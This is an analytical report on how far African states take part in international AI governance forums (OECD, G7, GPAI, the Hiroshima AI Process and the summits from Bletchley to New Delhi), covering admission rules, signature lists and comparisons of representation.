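# African states in OECD and G7 AI governance and in the AI summits from Bletchley onwards

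## The forums and the ways a state can take part

Since 2019, governments have written several of the best-known international texts on artificial intelligence (AI) in a few small forums. These texts include a set of principles, a code of conduct for companies and several summit declarations. The forums are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Group of Seven (G7), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Rich countries founded most of these forums and hold most of the seats. African states, which make up 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations, hold very few.

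Whether African states count as represented depends on which kind of participation one measures. A government can send a minister to a summit, sign a declaration, commit to principles that other governments drafted, or hold a seat from which it can block a decision. It may do any of these without the others.

### What each forum produces

The OECD dates from 1961 and has 38 members, mostly high-income countries and none of them African. Its committees compare policies and draft standards, which its Council adopts. Only members can vote in the Council. In May 2019 the Council adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities scoped the text in four meetings before an OECD committee drafted it. It contains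 five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and workers' skills. A Recommendation is a political commitment that the OECD expects governments to do their best to carry out, whereas an OECD Decision is binding. Non-member states may also make this commitment, and any state that does, member or not, is called an Adherent.

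The G7 began in 1975, when the leaders of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Italy met at Rambouillet in France. Canada joined a year later, and the European Union also attends. The French Foreign Ministry describes the group as having "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members" (*France's action in the G7*, 2025). Each year one of the seven holds the presidency, runs the meetings and decides which non-members to invite. The meetings produce communiqués and ministerial declarations, which no court can enforce. For example, at the June 2026 summit in Evian, France, the leaders agreed to share evaluations of AI models and to seek common standards for assessing them, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026).

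Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020, and in July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI. It now has 46 member countries as well as the EU. A Council of ministers and senior non-government figures sets its direction. A Plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy papers and decide on new members, according to the partnership's own description, *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. More than 500 specialists do the research and advise on policy. GPAI produces reports, projects and ministerial declarations, none of which legally binds its members.

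In May 2023 the G7, chaired by Japan, began the Hiroshima AI Process in response to generative AI. By the end of October its leaders had agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the resulting framework as the first policy package on human-centred AI that the G7's leaders agreed together. The code lists eleven actions for companies rather than states, from identifying risks to helping users recognise AI-made content. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers developers only "voluntary guidance". In May 2024 Japan launched the Friends Group, a wider group of countries that support the process.

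The summit series began in November 2023, when the British government invited other governments and AI companies to discuss the risks of the most capable systems. Computer Weekly reported that the British minister announced South Korea and France as the next hosts in the opening remarks. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will meet in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Each host chooses the theme and the guests, and the summits usually produce a declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments "resolve" to study the risks together and build policies in response, but they accept that national approaches may differ and set no deadlines or penalties.

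### The Observatory has no members

In February 2020 the OECD also opened a public website, the OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI). It is a platform for data and analysis, not a body that countries belong to. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, its main catalogue of government policy, the Policy Navigator, covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. Entries in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* range from Canada's national AI strategy to a Turkish tool for marking exam answers and a municipal ordinance from Escobar in Argentina.

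Official contact points in governments and international organisations supply and update the entries, together with the Observatory's own experts. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) explains that a country can write in to ask for unlisted policies to be included. The figure of "more than 80" therefore measures how widely the OECD collects information, and it counts organisations as well as countries. A government with an entry gains some visibility, and its officials can compare their work with that of others, but the entry gives them no seat, vote or role in drafting.

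The Observatory has no member states, so African states can only be counted by their membership of the OECD or GPAI, or by their adherence to the AI Principles. Each of these has its own list and rules.

### A ladder of participation

The ways a state can take part, ranked roughly from least to most say, are being catalogued, attending, signing, adhering, joining, voting, and chairing or hosting. A state need not go through them in order.

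The OECD can catalogue a state's AI policies even if the state belongs to neither GPAI nor the Friends Group. In December 2024, an earlier version of the OECD's database, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), included Uganda, Mauritius and Tunisia. None of the three belongs to either group, and none was represented at Bletchley.

Kenya attended the 2026 G7 summit at Evian as one of several guests of the French presidency, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026). How much a guest can do varies. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, writes that France also included Kenya and others in the preliminary deliberations. In closing remarks published by the G7 Research Group, President Macron went further and credited the members and their partner countries with coordinating the work "from start to finish", though a host has reason to describe its own summit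 that way. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is somewhat firmer evidence. It records that Egypt, Kenya and South Korea "also support" it, but the seven leaders speak as "we" and the partners appear in a separate sentence. The statement concerns economic growth, so it is not evidence that Kenya influenced the G7's decisions on AI.

Nigeria's government was among those that endorsed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. The countries represented at the summit endorsed the declaration, but a state could also endorse it without having attended. New Zealand was not represented at Bletchley and joined the declaration in October 2024. The wording was almost a year old by then, so a state's endorsement is little evidence that it helped write the text.

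A government that adheres to the OECD AI Principles faces more scrutiny than one that signs a summit declaration, which brings no policy review. In 2021 Egypt became the first African and Arab state to adhere, and the OECD has since reviewed how far Egyptian policy puts the Principles into effect, looking for gaps and comparing Egypt with other countries. However, adherence does not give a non-member a vote on the text. Egypt had no vote in the OECD Council when it rewrote the definition of an "AI system" in November 2023 or when it revised the Principles again in May 2024.

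Joining means belonging to a group with a membership list. Morocco is on the Hiroshima Friends Group list that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dated August 2026. Members exchange information and met in person in Tokyo in 2025 and 2026, with a third meeting due there in February 2027. They adopted an action plan at the second meeting, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP is an advocacy group that belongs to the companion scheme for companies and organisations. Japan launched the Friends Group about six months after the G7 issued the code of conduct, so Morocco joined in support of a text that others had finished.

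Senegal has a say in decisions as a member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). In *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026), a paper for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, Senegal describes itself as GPAI's first African member country. GPAI's members take part "on equal footing" and admit new countries by consensus, so Senegal can withhold its agreement to a new member just as France or the United States can. Companies, civil society groups and other international organisations attend the GPAI Plenary as observers, who can join the discussion but have no power of decision.

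Chairing or hosting gives a state control over the agenda and often over the guest list. No African state has hosted a summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and the G7 presidency rotates only among its seven member countries. The nearest African example is President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, who co-chairs the new AI for Good Global Commission, as Whitehead (2026) reported in July in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*. The commission is a separate body, so the role gives Rwanda no authority in the OECD, the G7 or GPAI.

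### Episodic and structural participation

The ways of taking part also differ in how secure they are. Participation is episodic when a state takes part at the invitation of a host or chair, with no right to return. It is structural when the forum's rules give the state a standing right to take part, such as a seat, a vote or a guaranteed share for its region.

The G7's guest lists are the clearest example of episodic participation. France invited South Africa, Rwanda, Egypt, Burkina Faso and the African Union Commission, the African Union's executive body, to the 2019 Biarritz summit. According to the French Foreign Ministry, South Africa was the only one of these that Canada invited in 2025. France then invited Kenya and Egypt in 2026. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and does not have to invite any of them. At least one African leader has attended each of these summits,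 but a government that cannot count on being invited back will find it hard to pursue a proposal from one year to the next.

Senegal's place in GPAI is structural because it does not lapse when the chair changes, as long as Senegal meets the conditions of membership. But the place belongs only to Senegal, since GPAI's published conditions reserve no share for Africa and nothing obliges Senegal to consult its neighbours before a decision. A standing right for one state is weaker than a standing right for the region, though both are structural.

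Adherence and the Friends Group do not fit neatly into either kind. They are steadier than an invitation because they last from year to year, but they give an African government no control over the text it has agreed to support.

### Why voluntary texts matter to states outside the room

A government can lose by being absent even if none of these texts is binding, because later negotiators, companies and ministries take up voluntary texts, including in countries that had no part in drafting them. The lack of binding force does limit the loss somewhat. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which welcomed the Hiroshima process, warned the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

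The OECD's AI Principles are the clearest case of one forum's text shaping the work of others. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted them, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) welcomed their own AI principles, which drew on the OECD's. South Africa belongs to the G20 but had no vote in the OECD Council that adopted the original. *AI Watch*, JD Supra's tracker of AI regulation, counts the Hiroshima principles and code among later initiatives that the OECD text contributed to. GPAI now requires applicants to adhere to the Principles, so a state must accept them before it can vote there.

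Companies take part through the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a framework in which developers report publicly on how they apply the code, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in the first group to do so. By early May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports. That month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, aimed at small and medium-sized firms as well as the makers of large models, and said that more than 50 companies had pledged to take part. Reporting is voluntary, but people in Lagos and Nairobi use the same large models as people in Paris, and the questions developers answer about those models come from a code that the G7 agreed.

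Since the Evian summit, states may have more to lose by being absent. G7 leaders met the heads of leading AI companies at the summit to discuss access to the most advanced models. Bitter writes that days earlier the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and that the company shut them down worldwide. Bitter also mentions reports of a US-led coalition with a "trusted partner" programme. If access to the best systems comes to depend on such arrangements, a state outside them would lose that access as well as the chance to influence a communiqué.

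The effect on national policy is harder to measure. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* reports that by May 2023 governments had entered over 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the Principles, from more than 70 jurisdictions. That number comes from the OECD's own database, and a policy can agree with broad principles without having been influenced by them. There is more direct evidence of influence in Egypt, which has begun working with the OECD on a five-year national AI strategy, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Begins OECD Cooperation on Five-Year AI Strategy*. The Egyptian government has not made clear whether the new plan will strengthen, replace or follow its existing strategy for 2025 to 2030.

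## What the admission rules allow

No published rule of the OECD, GPAI or the Friends Group excludes a state for being African. The forums differ in how many other governments must agree before a state is admitted, and in what it can decide after joining.

### Joining the OECD or adhering to its Principles

Full OECD membership would bring a vote on the AI Principles, but it is the slowest way to take part. *Vers l’adhésion du Maroc* (Berg, 2026) suggests that Morocco could apply between late 2030 and spring 2031, after the football World Cup. Accession then has eight stages and takes several years, during which the candidate aligns its policies with OECD standards. On that schedule, Morocco would not vote in the OECD Council until well into the 2030s.

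Adherence to the Principles is much quicker. The Recommendation invites governments that have not yet adhered to do so, and its text sets no fee or test. The OECD credits "Adherents" with updating the Principles in 2024, though adherents outside the OECD had no vote on the changes.

Egypt appears to be the only African state to have adhered to the OECD Recommendation on AI. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) listed eight non-members that had adhered by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number of non-members at ten, which would leave one unidentified. But the OECD counted 47 adherents in January 2026, including its 38 members. That leaves nine non-members, which implies that Saudi Arabia was the only one to join after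 December 2023. An African state could have adhered since the January 2026 count.

### Getting into GPAI

GPAI membership offers more than adherence does, because members make decisions together. The current rules date from GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, and most of them are in a concept note that GPAI ministers approved (GPAI, 2024).

A government that wants to join GPAI first emails its Secretariat, which the OECD hosts. After a preliminary examination, for which the published procedure gives no criteria, the government may receive an application form. GPAI may also invite it to meetings while the application is open. The Secretariat passes the completed form to the members as submitted, and they decide by consensus. A successful applicant then exchanges letters with the OECD. GPAI accepts applications at any time but sets no deadline for answering them.

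*About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists three conditions that an applicant must meet and keep meeting. It must adhere to the OECD AI Principles. It must show that it plays a proactive role in responsible AI, grounded in human rights, at home and internationally. It must also show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to GPAI's work. The applicant also commits to paying dues of EUR 20,000 a year.

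The dues are unlikely to stop many applicants. Before the merger, members contributed EUR 54,000, and even that is a small sum for a government. But the fee is flat, so Senegal owes as much as Singapore, and OECD members pay no separate fee because they already fund the OECD's core budget. Taking part costs more than joining. Under the earlier rules, GPAI members had to pay for their own officials' travel, and the country that chairs the Council is still expected to pay for its ministerial meeting. Attending the Plenary remotely can reduce travel costs.

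Adhering to the Principles also requires little, although most African states would need to complete a separate procedure with the OECD. Saudi Arabia completed both steps in about eight months.

Several African states could probably meet the condition on experts today. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) describes language models that Egypt and Nigeria have developed for their own languages, and Masakhane, a research community that has built open tests covering more than 100 African languages. It also reports skills shortages and an outflow of trained people, which would affect a small administration more than Egypt's or Nigeria's. Still, GPAI asks for the capacity to nominate knowledgeable people, and a country can have a few such people without much of an AI industry.

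The proactive role is harder to prove because so much depends on the members' judgment. An older GPAI document, *Membership and Observers* (2021), suggested checking applicants against Freedom House's scores for political freedom, the V-Dem data on democracy, an index of AI surveillance and several rankings of AI development. The draft application letter included questions about five years of central government spending on AI research and, where figures existed, the number of AI patents. Many African governments would have had little to report. Even in 2026, the OECD found that most African countries had no national AI strategy.

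That checklist predates the current rules, and GPAI may no longer use it. In February 2026 the members admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, so a poor democracy score alone can hardly disqualify a country now.

An African application is most likely to fail at the consensus requirement. Even a government that meets every written condition needs the agreement of all 46 member countries, any of which may have a dispute with it unrelated to AI. In November 2021 GPAI accepted five candidates and turned down four, "at least for the moment", according to Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021), which did not name the four. Israel got in after its ambassador to international organisations in Paris and his delegation had lobbied for several months. A government with only a few diplomats in Paris would struggle to do the same.

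The 2024 rules lowered the price of membership but removed some provisions in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) that had favoured newcomers and poorer countries.

| | Rules of 2022 | Rules since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a new member | Two-thirds majority if any member objects | Consensus of all members |
| Commitment to principles | Adhere to the OECD AI Principles, or endorse a copy of them in GPAI's own terms | Adhere to the OECD AI Principles |
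| Annual contribution | Equal shares, EUR 54,000 by 2024; exceptions possible | EUR 20,000 for members outside the OECD |
| Place reserved for an emerging or developing country | One of six government seats on the Steering Committee | None |

GPAI's members said in July 2024 that they wanted poorer countries to join, and promised "a particular focus on low and middle-income countries" in their New Delhi declaration, published by India's Press Information Bureau. When it announced the merger, the OECD (2024) also said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies committed to the Recommendation. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia, both rich, have joined since then. When the ministers met again in February 2026, the co-chairs' summary from GPAI (2026) described expansion "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective but set no target for any region.

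### What a member can decide

GPAI members exercise power mainly in the Plenary, where each has a seat and every decision, including on the budget, needs consensus. Delegates receive documents three weeks in advance and can work in English or French, which helps French-speaking Senegal. The Council, where ministers represent the same members, endorses the Plenary's work.

Each year the Plenary picks a smaller Steering Group from the countries that want to serve, along with representatives of business, civil society and the expert centres. The group was designed to meet about once a month. It prepares agendas, work programmes and membership proposals but does not decide on them. A government with a seat can still change a proposal before most members see it. The line-up planned for the rest of 2024 came from two older committees and included no African government. The seat reserved for an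 emerging or developing country would have given Senegal a better chance of joining.

Observers can speak in the Plenary but cannot take part in its decisions. A non-member country can become an observer only if the Plenary agrees by consensus. An African government therefore needs the same consensus to become an observer as it would to join as a member.

The concept note promises equal footing to countries that are admitted, which it defines as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of GPAI's operation. One result was a plan to let citizens of every member country compete for jobs in the Secretariat. However, although GPAI's members approve their own budget, it then forms part of the OECD's overall budget, on which Senegal has no vote. The promise is also political rather than legal. In July 2024, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024)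 classed the concept note and the declaration it was attached to as non-binding instruments.

### Egypt and Senegal

Egypt and Senegal have gone further in these forums than any other African state, but by different steps. Egypt adhered to the OECD AI Principles in 2021 but is not on GPAI's list of members. Senegal has belonged to GPAI since 22 November 2022, when it was admitted at the partnership's Tokyo summit, according to the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF 2022). In a declaration from that summit, GPAI (2022) welcomed Senegal together with Argentina, Serbia and Türkiye. More than a year later, Senegal was still not on the OECD's list of adherents.

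Under the 2022 rules, an applicant that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation could instead endorse principles that GPAI had copied from it word for word into an annex. According to the concept note, every member had done one or the other, so Senegal, which had not adhered, must have used the annex. All existing members then joined the new partnership through the merger without reapplying. A state in Senegal's 2022 position would now have to adhere to the Recommendation first and then win the support of every member, whereas Senegal needed two-thirds at most.

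Egypt has met the first condition for five years, and on paper it looks strong on the others. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2020, updated it in 2025, and has a national framework for governing AI. Saudi Arabia adhered four years after Egypt but became the first Arab member of GPAI, as Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reported. It had also submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI Observatory.

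Egypt's absence does not prove that GPAI keeps African states out. Peru, Romania and Ukraine had also adhered by the end of 2023, and they are not members either. Egypt may never have applied, its application may be pending, or a member may have objected. The rules are compatible with all three possibilities, so they cannot explain why Egypt is not a member. The same caution applies to Kenya, Nigeria and the other African states outside GPAI, because GPAI's public list shows members but not applicants.

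### Talks short of membership

The OECD has mainly offered African governments outside GPAI a series of meetings. The first OECD–African Union AI Dialogue took place behind closed doors in Paris in March 2024, with British support. The OECD's *Building the foundations for collaboration* describes two days of presentations and discussion, followed by a visit to a French research centre. The topics included regulation, skills, computing power and the AI strategy that the African Union was then drafting. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation that took part, named Algeria, Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Djibouti, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya among the participants.

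Egypt hosted the second dialogue in Cairo that November, and 20 African Union states attended. Britain again supported the event and the OECD shaped the programme. In one workshop, participants worked on the outline of an African Charter on Trustworthy AI, and the African delegates planned to use the results for a first draft. The OECD acknowledged in its account of the event that "African voices are underrepresented in the development of international instruments". The dialogue did little to address this directly, because the texts under discussion were Africa's own. It gave African governments help with their strategy and charter, but no say over the OECD's Principles.

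In Cairo, Juraj Čorba, a Slovak official who was then co-chair of GPAI, said that more information on joining GPAI would follow soon, and in the meantime he invited more Africans into its expert community. That offer has some substance, since the Secretariat can itself invite experts to improve the regional balance, whether or not their governments are members. Africans made up 12 per cent of the more than 170 participants from member and non-member countries at a GPAI workshop in Tokyo, according to ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). But the experts' role is advisory, and the Plenary must approve anything they publish under GPAI's name.

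The most recent meeting may give African officials more influence. In March 2026 the OECD, the French development agency and the British foreign ministry brought together officials and experts from 12 African countries in Nairobi, with Kenya's government as co-host. Their discussions feed into the OECD AI Policy Toolkit, a guide to designing and carrying out AI policies that follow the Principles. GPAI's ministers have said that countries outside the partnership should help create the toolkit.

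Participants in Nairobi raised problems that a guide written only in Paris might cover only briefly, such as how to govern AI systems that foreign companies build and run abroad. They also favoured adapting existing data protection and consumer laws before writing new AI legislation. If the finished toolkit reflects these views, African officials will have influenced how governments apply the Principles. The Principles themselves were not up for discussion, and attending the Nairobi meeting does not entitle a government to attend the next one.

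### The G7 writes and the Friends Group supports

The Hiroshima AI Process has an inner group that nobody can apply to join and an outer one, the Friends Group, that is easy to enter. When the Friends Group began in May 2024, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, said its members would work with Japan to implement the principles and code that the G7 had already agreed, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries that support the "spirit" of the process. This is a low requirement, and no member has to agree to amend anything for another country to join.

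The G7 continued to draft on its own after the Friends Group was launched. In December 2024, seven months after the launch, it finished the framework through which AI developers report on how they follow the code. According to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 discussed the framework under Italy's presidency and concluded those discussions itself. Viet Nam joined the Friends Group that month, too late to have had much influence even if the group had been given a role.

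The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) issued in March shows most clearly what members can shape. Every item is voluntary. Members and partner organisations will hold workshops on the OECD Principles and the reporting framework, run seminars, share examples of AI in use and offer training courses. No item involves revising the principles or the code.

Egypt is the only African country whose government leads any part of the plan. Its communications ministry shares responsibility for seminars and round tables on AI governance with the Japanese ministry, a Singaporean agency, and companies and other organisations including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The annex details what Singapore and Thailand intend to do but has no entry for Egypt. Thailand's foreign ministry will co-host a workshop to test a prototype of the OECD toolkit and collect Southeast Asian views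 on it. An African member could propose something similar.

Members can also volunteer for the plan's study of interoperability, meaning how well different sets of AI rules work together. Participating governments can compare the Hiroshima texts with their own frameworks. An African government could use this comparison to show where the code fits badly with its law or with the African Union's strategy. The Japanese ministry, the Singaporean agency and a preparatory school in South Korea have led the study so far, which suggests that the entry requirements are not very demanding. However, the findings will not be binding, so the G7 can ignore them.

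Elsewhere in the plan, African countries appear mainly as recipients. The United Nations Development Programme, for instance, will help 14 governments expand African infrastructure by arranging access to computing power and technical training. This help may be worth more to a ministry than a mention in a communiqué, but it does not give the ministry a say in the code.

Senegal may have a better formal route into the Hiroshima process through GPAI than Egypt has through the Friends Group. In February 2026, GPAI's ministers listed improvements to the reporting framework among the partnership's key projects, and every member, including Senegal, must consent to GPAI's work programme.

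### At the summits, the host decides

The AI summits have no charter, secretariat or membership list, so governments cannot apply to join. The host draws up the guest list and leads the drafting of the declaration. Guests can comment on a draft if the host circulates one in time, but no standing rule entitles them to see or block the text.

Summit hosts do not have to explain their choice of guests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official guidance for Bletchley, announced a gathering of "international governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and experts in research", but did not explain why Britain chose one government over another. Britain first published the guidance on 25 September 2023 and added the list of confirmed attendees in the last update, on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. An African government left off the list therefore had no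 time to object and no criterion on which to base an objection.

Signing a summit declaration can be less restricted than attending the summit. India added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala to the New Delhi declaration after its summit had closed, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026). Like New Zealand with the Bletchley declaration, they accepted a finished text.

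GPAI's Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, on the margins of the AI summit. As a GPAI member, Senegal was entitled to attend the Council meeting regardless of who hosted it, but it needed an invitation from India to take part in the summit. It will need one from Switzerland for the 2027 summit in Geneva.

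## What membership and signature lists show

Official lists of members, adherents and signatories are the easiest evidence on African participation to check. A fair comparison counts only the countries, not the organisations that also appear on the lists. The European Union is on most of them, the African Union Commission signed in Paris, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

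### Eight lists, from no African states to twelve

The OECD has no African members. It counts 47 adherents to its AI Principles, of which apparently only Egypt is African, and Senegal is the only African country among the 46 in *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The Hiroshima Friends Group has more. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed 69 countries in the group in August 2026, including six in Africa: Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal.

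African countries appear more often on the summit texts. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that the UK government listed at Bletchley. The same three were among the 27 countries whose ministers signed the Seoul statement six months later, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Leaders in Seoul also issued a separate declaration, which had fewer signatories. The Paris list, which the Canadian prime minister's office published through the newswire CNW (2025), has 58 countries, of which seven are African: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

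The New Delhi declaration has the longest signature list. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) names 90 countries that endorsed it, 12 of them African: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania.

African states were underrepresented at both Bletchley and New Delhi relative to their share of UN membership. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28 per cent, but had three of the 28 places at Bletchley, or 10.7 per cent. Dividing 10.7 by 28 gives a ratio of 0.38, where 1 would be parity and would have meant eight African places. At New Delhi the ratio was 0.48, with 12 African signatories where parity would have meant 25.

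The table repeats the calculation with two other baselines, Africa's share of the world's population (about 19 per cent) and its share of the world's economic output at market exchange rates (about 2.5 per cent).

| List | African countries | Share | Relative to share of states (28%) | Relative to share of people (19%) | Relative to share of output (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 0 of 38 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
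| Adherents to the OECD AI Principles | 1 of 47 | 2.1% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| GPAI members | 1 of 46 | 2.2% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | 6 of 69 | 8.7% | 0.31 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 3 of 28 | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 3 of 27 | 11.1% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 4.4 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 7 of 58 | 12.1% | 0.43 | 0.64 | 4.8 |
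| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 12 of 90 | 13.3% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 5.3 |

Small changes in who is counted barely affect these figures. If New Zealand, which signed late, is included, African states are three of 29 at Bletchley, or 10.3 per cent. If the Vatican, which is not a UN member, is excluded from the Paris list, Africa's share there is 12.3 per cent.

### The verdict can reverse

Africa is under-represented on every list relative to its number of states or its population. Relative to its economic output at market exchange rates, it is over-represented in the Friends Group and on all four summit texts, by a factor of five in New Delhi. Market rates understate African output because prices there are lower. Adjusting for prices roughly doubles Africa's share of output to 5 per cent, but its share of the Bletchley list is still more than twice that. In GPAI, Africa's share of members is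 close to its share of output at market rates, and a second African member would take it above.

Computing power gives an even lower baseline. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. All other countries together have about 10 per cent, so Africa's share must be smaller than the 10.7 per cent of places it had at Bletchley. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, found that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. If seats were allocated in proportion to these clusters, Africa's fair share in 2024 would have been zero, and Senegal's membership of GPAI would count as over-representation.

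The choice between these baselines depends on what a seat is for. If it is for governments that can carry out the commitments, output or computing power is a reasonable guide. Much of the Bletchley declaration concerns companies that build the most capable models, and a government with no such company in its territory has less to implement. If a seat is for those who will live with the results, population is a better guide. The summit texts give grounds for using population, since the Bletchley signatories wanted AI to be designed and used "for the good of all" and those in New Delhi wrote of benefits "shared by humanity".

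None of the forums allocates places to its other members by share of world output. Iceland, Luxembourg and Malta hold three of GPAI's 46 places, though together they have fewer than two million people and a tiny share of world output. Africa, with about 1.5 billion people, holds one. Africa's small economy does not by itself justify its single place, since Malta has the same number with a much smaller economy.

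Governments sign and join as states, so the share of states is the most natural baseline for these lists, but it gives Seychelles the same weight as Nigeria. The population column in the table does not fix this, because it compares a share of signatories with a share of people. A more consistent measure is the number of Africans who live in signatory countries. For Bletchley that is around 310 million, a fifth of the continent's population, and most of them are Nigerians. For Paris it is about 430 million, and for New Delhi about 490 million, or nearly a third. The number of African signatories rose fourfold between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the number of Africans living in signatory countries rose by only about 60 per cent. Nigeria's absence from the New Delhi list accounts for much of the difference.

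### Longer lists and returning signatories

The share of African signatories has risen at every summit, but slowly. Their number rose from three at Bletchley to 12 in India. Had Africa's share stayed at the Bletchley level of 10.7 per cent, India's list of 90 countries would still have included nine or ten African ones. The longer list therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, and a larger African share for the rest.

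About 6 per cent of African states signed at Bletchley, compared with 18 per cent of all other UN members. In New Delhi the figures were 22 and 56 per cent. Between the two summits, African states went from about a third as likely to sign as other states to about two-fifths as likely, but the gap between the groups widened from 12 percentage points to 34.

The four summit texts carry 25 signatures from 15 African states. Only Kenya and Rwanda signed all four. Nigeria signed the first three, and Morocco and Senegal signed in Paris and New Delhi. The other ten signed only one text. Djibouti and South Africa signed in Paris, and Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania signed in New Delhi. The remaining 39 African states signed none.

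Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 18 signed every later text. These were two of the three African countries and 16 of the 25 others, or about two-thirds of each group. This suggests that the African governments that took part from the start have kept signing at about the same rate as the others, and that the larger gap is in how few African governments attended Bletchley.

The change from Paris to New Delhi looks less even between African and other countries. Of the 51 non-African countries that signed in Paris, all but Monaco, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Djibouti, Nigeria and South Africa, three of the seven African signatories in Paris, did not. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the list does not record reasons. A government may have objected to the text, missed the deadline or not answered. Still, Nigeria and South Africa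 have two of Africa's largest economies, and neither endorsed the declaration of a summit that its host presented as a platform for developing countries.

African states that have adopted a national AI strategy seem more likely to have signed a summit text. In *AI governance in Africa*, the OECD listed 17 African countries that had adopted one by April 2026, including Lesotho, which also appears among the countries still drafting one. Seven of the 17 (41 per cent) have signed at least one summit text, compared with eight of the 37 African states without an adopted strategy on that list (22 per cent). The other ten countries with a strategy are among the 39 African states that appear on none of the four signature lists: Algeria, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania, Tunisia, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

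### The 118 states outside seven initiatives

The UN advisory body made a broader count in 2024, and its result has become a standard figure for exclusion from AI governance. It took seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- GPAI's ministerial declaration (2022)
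- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' text (2024)

It then counted how many of these each of the UN's 193 members had itself endorsed. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union did not count as endorsement.

By this rule, 118 states were party to none of the seven. Seven states were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations report also gave figures for each UN regional group. In the African Group, 48 of 54 states (89 per cent) were party to none, compared with 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1 of 23 in Eastern Europe, and 0 of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe, North America and Australia.

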